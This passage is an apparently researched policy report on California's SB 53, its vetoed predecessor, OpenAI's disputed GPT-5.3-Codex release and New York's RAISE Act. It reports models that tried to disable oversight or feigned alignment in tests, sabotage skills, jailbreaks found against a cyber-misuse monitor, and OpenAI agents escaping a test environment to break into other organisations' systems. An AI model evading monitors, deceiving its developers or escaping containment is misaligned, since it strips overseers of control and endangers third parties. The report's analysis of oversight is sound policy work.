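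Even with more staff, the Commission would have to expect a political backlash from the United States if it fined OpenAI or Anthropic. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million penalty against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

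## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide how much risk it allows. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. This gave the state the power to penalise OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters there, for breaking their own frameworks, seven months before the European Commission could fine them under the AI Act.

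### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had tried a stricter bill first. His SB 1047 of 2024 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the system down fully. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, a new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the bill covered.

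Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, fearing that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor. In his veto message he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in the matter. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

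This reasoning does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute and then companies by revenue. More likely, he signed it because it required much less of the companies than the earlier bill had. By then he also had the evidence he had asked for, in a report he had commissioned.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead that report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no bill but described its approach as "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should draw on developers' expertise, because they know their models best, and others should be able to check developers' claims.

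The argument rests partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, and oil companies knew more about climate change than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues did not suggest that AI companies had the same motives. They noted that many had already published safety frameworks, but said it was too early to know whether real accountability would follow.

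They also found that evidence of severe risks had grown since the veto, much of it from the companies themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The voluntary frameworks helped make the case for a law because these companies reported how close their models were to the thresholds they had set.

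Bommasani and colleagues did not think publication was enough. Developers can disclose only what they know, and the technology is too new for them to know all its risks. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied than any company's staff, and they have no commercial reason to play down what they find. They therefore recommended legal protection for researchers who test models without the developer's permission, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents.

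Wiener responded on 9 July 2025 by expanding SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill followed the report's recommendations on publication, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but the final text does not protect outside researchers.

It also builds openly on the companies' voluntary work. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers have already established publishing a framework "as an industry best practice", but that not every developer reports consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The findings conclude that the state therefore needs mandatory, standardised reporting. Making an existing practice compulsory made the bill easier to defend but also limited how much it could add.

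### What legislators dropped

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025. Most concessions to its opponents came in amendments dated 5 September, a week before the final votes. The table compares the two bills, using the committee's analysis and *California's SB 53*, a legal explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September amendments | SB 53 as signed |
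|---|---|---|---|
| Financial threshold | $100 million to train the model | $100 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue, for the full duties |
| Independent audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
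| Who can change which developers it covers | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and moved companies' assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential summaries. The Assembly passed the amended bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day.

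Losing the audits mattered most, because they were the bill's main means of carrying out the "verify" half of the report's advice. Their 2030 start date would have given an auditing profession several years to develop.

### Which companies and risks the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

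A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

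The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and a danger must satisfy both. The first part sets the scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second part requires the model to do at least one of the following in that incident:

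- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The scale is far smaller than that of the catastrophes in Anthropic's first policy, but the definition still excludes many harms. Thousands of small frauds involving a model would not meet it, because no single incident would be large enough. A cyberattack in which a criminal directed a model step by step would probably not meet it either, because a human would be overseeing the model. The definition also excludes political manipulation, which the EU Code requires companies to assess, and discrimination, which the Code requires them to consider.

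The definition also expressly excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### The framework

Under section 22757.12 of the law, a large frontier developer must write a framework for its frontier models, implement it, comply with it and publish it prominently on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

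1. following national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and how well the safeguards work;
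6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. governing itself so that it actually carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

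Most of the ten subjects also appear in the voluntary frameworks. However, the list doesn't require a rule for halting release or development, which most of those frameworks had. The fourth subject comes closest, but it only requires the company to describe how it reviews the evidence as part of its decision. A company can comply by describing either an if-then commitment or a case-by-case judgement.

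Internal use gets more attention in SB 53 than it did in many voluntary promises, appearing in the fourth and tenth subjects and in a separate reporting duty. In tests, some advanced models had tried to disable oversight or had pretended to share their developers' aims. Bommasani and colleagues had explained that internal use matters because a model can do this inside the company before any customer has access to it. They compared such models to dangerous biological research, which governments regulate whether or not anyone releases the results. SB 53 names internal use explicitly, whereas it is still disputed whether the EU's rules cover a model that escapes during testing.

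The four verbs in the main duty impose different requirements. A company that writes and publishes a framework but never assigns anyone to carry it out has failed to implement it, while one that sets up the procedures but skips a promised evaluation before a release has failed to comply. The duty to comply covers only the framework the company publishes under the law, so it probably does not apply to Anthropic's more ambitious voluntary policy.

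The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", so the company first decides for itself whether a change counts. No one has to approve the justification. A company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, release the model, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change, although the text does not settle whether the company may rely on the new version before publishing it. The statute also does not require companies to keep old versions online, which would help outsiders compare them.

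A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it has removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, so a court could still examine the missing passages.

### Reports to the public and the state

Several reporting duties surround the framework, and some of them apply to smaller frontier developers as well.

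| What the company reports | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new or substantially modified model | All | The public | By the time of release |
| Summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large | The public | By the time of release |
| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
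| A critical safety incident | All | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

A company may include the public report on a model, which the law calls a transparency report, in its system card or model card. The report must give basic facts such as the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also say how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to fulfil its framework. This last item lets readers compare the company's promises with its account of what it did for a particular model.

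The summaries of internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The company can set its own reasonable timetable if it tells the office in writing.

An event is a critical safety incident only if it belongs to one of four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
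- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

Legislators narrowed some categories to cover only events that cause actual harm. As a result, if a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt. Under the EU Code, the company would have five days to report the same theft. This is one of the weakest parts of the California law, because the harm from stolen weights may come months later, when a warning would be too late to help. Only the deception category can require a report before anyone is harmed.

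Members of the public may also report incidents, though the office does not have to review these reports. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. It may accept a federal reporting system as a substitute if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. A company that chose to follow the federal rules instead would violate SB 53 if it broke them.

### False statements and whistleblowers

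SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

This ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers documents that the law does not require, such as blog posts and voluntary policies. California may be unable to make Anthropic keep a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company could still be liable if it falsely told the public that it had kept one.

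SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report their company to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is breaking SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not forbid such reports by contract or punish employees for making them. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

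Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except that none of them sees a report in which they are accused.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who is eligible for protection. The criticism is fair for contractors. The committee's analysis confirms that the amendments removed protection from outside red-teamers and auditors, who are among the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw. Employees outside the safety teams have more protection than the headline suggests. An older section of California's Labor Code already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to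 break its own framework, so an employee who reports such a breach should be protected whatever their job. That rule addresses a problem Bommasani and colleagues had raised, that releasing a model in defiance of a company's safety policy might break no law. However, an engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule still has less protection than a colleague on the team.

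### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers also have duties to publish and report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

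The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The California law does not specify how to count violations, so a court could impose a much larger total by counting each skipped evaluation or each day of delay separately. Even so, bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would probably worry these companies more than the fine.

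California's Department of Justice expected enforcement to cost about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it would need extra funding to cover this.

### No standard for acceptable risk

SB 53 describes the harm that companies must consider but sets no limit on how likely that harm may be. A company could accept a one in a million chance of catastrophe or a one in a hundred chance, and its framework would still cover the required subjects. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's supporters presented this as a virtue, since companies only had to be open about the approach they used.

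No state body approves a framework either, before or after publication. The Attorney General could sue over a framework that left out a required subject, but it would be much harder to sue over one that covered every subject badly. The law does not require a licence to train or release a model, and it does not let the state order a recall. Legislators acknowledged in their findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but they did not impose a general duty to do so.

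SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach to the EU Code, which sets detailed criteria and gives the regulator much more information than the public. Under SB 53, the public can read a company's framework, apart from redactions, and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. However, the criteria are loose, and no official has a duty to check the company's work.

### The arguments at its passage

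Supporters argued that the law would place little burden on responsible companies. The Secure AI Project, one of three groups that sponsored the bill, wrote with its allies that the requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California promised "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while allowing innovation to continue. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) emphasised the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents.

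Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, would have preferred a federal law, but it also warned that without SB 53 competition could push companies to scale back their own safety and disclosure programmes. This is the best argument for making an existing practice compulsory, because a company that publishes its risks voluntarily may suffer for its honesty, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. But the rule protects only disclosure and whatever promises a company chooses to keep in its framework. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic loosened its voluntary promise to pause, citing what competitors might do.

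The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They repeated Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small company can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The California report supported this objection, cautioning against thresholds based on developer size. The final text partly addresses it, because a small company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must still report incidents and publish basic facts. The law does not cover dangerous models below that figure, and legislators conceded in their findings that they might need to act on such models later.

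The same groups said a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. That concern is weaker, because the initial report need only contain a short, plain description and the company may amend it. Their warning that the Office of Emergency Services would become a target for hackers is more serious. The law requires the office to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict access to reports on internal use, but leaves the details to the office.

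Other companies questioned whether a state should make these rules at all. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a news report from September 2025, describes a letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state safety rules if they met federal or European standards. Legislators granted a similar allowance only for incident reports, and only for federal standards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills risked exceeding the constitutional limits on regulating commerce between states. Companies could conceivably also challenge the law on free speech grounds, since it compels them to publish. The California report had noted that American courts are more likely to uphold such duties when the information is factual and the burden is modest, which may favour a law that asks companies to describe their own practices.

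Lima-Strong thought SB 53 could become a template for other states if Congress did not override it (*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Critics who thought the law too weak focused on the late amendments. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking and left loopholes in the state's ability to police AI safety. The privacy group EPIC noted in its *California Tech Legislation Roundup* that several testing and safety requirements had been removed. Even the Assembly committee called the enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047.

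The critics' strongest argument is about verification. The Attorney General can enforce a framework only after learning that a company has broken it. Audits would have supplied that information routinely. Without them, the state depends on whistleblowers, on outsiders who spot contradictions in public documents, and on what the companies report about themselves. A large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any.

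## The first year of SB 53 and the first alleged breach

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group believed the company had skipped safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

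### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI wrote version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower. The framework tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds in each. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" model opens up an unprecedented route.

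| Category | High threshold | What High requires | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
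| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Strong security | Fully automates AI research |

In all three categories, OpenAI must halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Staff compile a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and describe its protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards against misuse protect the public from malicious users, while those against misalignment reduce the risk that the model itself causes harm, for example by sabotaging research or disabling the software that monitors it.

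OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than a general exception for competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Its published defence of GPT-5.3-Codex did not rely on this clause.

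### The disputed requirement

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's preset thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. It completed 80 percent of the simulated network attack scenarios, up from 53 percent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out.

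For such a model, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project read this literally and argued that OpenAI needed those safeguards because it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had them.

OpenAI pointed to the risk description in the same row of the framework's table, where the danger of a model bypassing the company's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had always meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had this autonomy, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not.

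The watchdog has the better reading of the framework. The autonomy condition appears in the column that describes the risk, not in the column that lists the requirements. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a Safeguards Report, and that a lack of autonomy did not excuse it from writing one.

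OpenAI's reading still has some basis, because the framework's entry on long-range autonomy also mentions a misalignment safeguards report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This matches the watchdog's reading and predates the dispute by ten months.

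Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company needed good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

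The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI described "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found little deception but much stronger sabotage skills than in earlier models. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made in its defence.

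OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test to rule that out.

If the requirement did apply, OpenAI probably broke it. The company monitored its staff's use of Codex, but only after the model had acted. It wrote in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

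Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI had instead put its interpretation in a note in the system card and promised to make the framework clearer in future versions. It presented the note as a clarification of what it had always meant, which would not trigger SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes, but if the watchdog's reading is correct, the note removed a requirement.

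### The Attorney General's response

A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office is not known to have sued or fined OpenAI over the release. The dispute remains unresolved because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 and no court has ruled on what the requirement meant.

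A court might interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, though SB 53 contains no such rule. The rule would help only when a promise has two reasonably clear meanings and the company has broken the promise under one of them. It would not make a promise of "appropriate" safeguards more definite.

### A new legal document and a new threshold

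On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the accusation, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its SB 53 framework. The document keeps the cybersecurity thresholds from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word but renames High and Critical as tiers 2 and 3. It leaves out the disputed requirement, and OpenAI instead promises "appropriate safety mitigations" adapted to the model and its deployment. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

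The new framework also omits the clause about competitors and the explicit duty to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk and indicates that it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. It describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

OpenAI may have made these changes for reasons other than the accusation. It needed a public summary of its framework for the EU Code, and a document for two jurisdictions may need more general language. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices, so California could argue that the Preparedness Framework still has some legal force. That argument is harder to make now that OpenAI has named the other document as the one the law requires.

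OpenAI's Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework. Constantin estimates that the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

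OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, OpenAI still linked to its announcement of version 2, and no version 3 is known to have appeared by early December. OpenAI had not promised the update, so its absence was not clearly a breach. The duty to halt development was firmer, but OpenAI had left it out of its legal framework three months before it first became relevant.

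It was also unclear who would carry out the voluntary framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework for these practices.

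By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. It also reported that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A safety case could correct the main weakness in the Codex decision, because OpenAI would have to write down why it believed a model lacked a dangerous ability. But California may be unable to enforce this requirement if it remains outside OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

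### Precise promises and vague ones

Critics can argue that adherence duties penalise precise promises and reward vague ones. They could point to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which describes how outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat a monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The testers found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI planned to fix the weaknesses but released the model anyway, judging that its combined safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

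The framework left that judgement to OpenAI, so these results gave a watchdog little basis for alleging a breach. The misalignment requirement specified both a trigger and a response, and this more precise promise led to an accusation. A lawyer advising another company could reasonably conclude that the company should make fewer precise promises.

Rules about what a framework must contain can limit this incentive, but only if they are specific enough. SB 53 prevents a company from ignoring internal risks altogether but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain. OpenAI could therefore remove the disputed requirement from its framework and still cover internal risks.

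The EU Code requires measurable tiers, which may help explain why OpenAI's thresholds stayed precise in its new document while its promised safeguards became more general. The Code also requires a company to say which safeguards it will use at each tier. The public version of OpenAI's framework does not match safeguards to tiers, though the full version may give the AI Office those details.

SB 53's ban on false statements also covers voluntary documents, but it works best against statements of fact. If OpenAI knew that its halt system took ten minutes, its claim of 35 seconds could be unlawful even if it appeared outside the framework the law requires. But the ban would not stop the company from abandoning the system later. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith, which makes it easier for a company to defend a claim that it complied with an ambiguous promise.

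Companies have a reputational reason to be precise, since researchers who compare frameworks can criticise vague ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. But his group could make its case only because OpenAI had published a specific requirement and a candid system card. A company with a vaguer framework and a less detailed system card might have avoided the embarrassment.

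Common standards would address the problem more directly. In August 2026, the policy group ARI (2026) proposed that the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards, with independent checks on compliance. A company would then gain nothing from a vague framework that failed the standard. This is the most convincing reply to the critics, but SB 53 contains no such rules. Under the present law, the critics' argument is sound, although one disputed case cannot show how strongly the incentive to be vague affects other companies.

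### What the first year produced

SB 53 does not create a public register of frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each designated a document as their framework under the law. METR lists twelve published safety policies, but the list does not show which companies have complied with SB 53.

Even less is public about what the Office of Emergency Services has received. Companies' summaries of internal risk are confidential. The first anonymised totals of incident reports are not due until 2027, so the public has no official count for the year in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems.

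The state could learn from the confidential summaries how OpenAI controlled GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company, which was the subject of the dispute. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal deployments companies must disclose. The paper suggests that companies report how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether testers have tried to make a model fool its monitors. The most sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders. If the office asked for this information, a company would find it harder to satisfy the law with a few general paragraphs.

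It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported any of its 2026 incidents to the office. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described a public disclosure that September, but this does not establish whether California had received a report. The Hugging Face break-in may not have required a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The only kind of incident the law covers without actual harm is one in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Escaping through a software flaw does not clearly meet that definition.

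On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Their letter accused the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California's Attorney General did not join them, although California already had a frontier AI law in force and OpenAI has its headquarters there. The California office does not comment on investigations, so it may have opened one without announcing it. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known from the law's first year.

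### Carnegie's advice on implementation

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed guidance for the law's next stage in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators decide on further rules. The report's contributors have close links to both the state and the companies: one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

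Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Codex dispute suggests that frameworks should be most detailed about which abilities trigger a safeguard, whether they do so separately or only in combination, and what evidence the company needs before it can conclude that a model lacks one of them. The company would still be free to choose its methods, and the Attorney General would have a definite promise to enforce.

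They recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they identify triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, as another early choice. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. In June, commenting on a proposal for mandatory federal testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the definition of a "critical safety incident" would determine whether rules could be enforced. It cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

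California law already defines the incidents that companies must report, but the definition is narrow. Better triage would help the Office of Emergency Services respond first to the most dangerous cases it receives, but it cannot help with a stolen model or an escaped agent that the company has no duty to report. To learn of such incidents before anyone is hurt, the state would need a broader reporting duty and enough staff to separate serious incidents from minor ones.

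## The laws of New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on California's SB 53. New York added an office that can extend companies' reporting duties by regulation, and Illinois added a requirement that the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year. South Korea co-hosted the summit at which companies promised to write safety frameworks, but its law regulates the most compute-intensive systems directly and does not appear to rely on a published framework.

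### How New York rewrote its bill

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. California had dropped a similar ban after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

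Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

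The amending act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one modelled on SB 53, including most of its legislative findings. It drops the ban on unreasonably dangerous models. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists three other changes that Hochul and legislators had agreed: lower penalties, a new oversight office, and a threshold based on revenue instead of the cost of computing power.

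The amended law uses California's thresholds, so a start-up that spends heavily on training before it has many customers would need no framework until its annual revenue passed $500 million. A test based on computing costs could have covered it sooner. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

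An early draft published by the New York State Senate contained two ideas that appear in neither the amended law nor the later Illinois one. The first was that a company had to write its safety protocol "with sufficient detail and specificity" for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it. The requirement that OpenAI called ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would hardly have met that standard.

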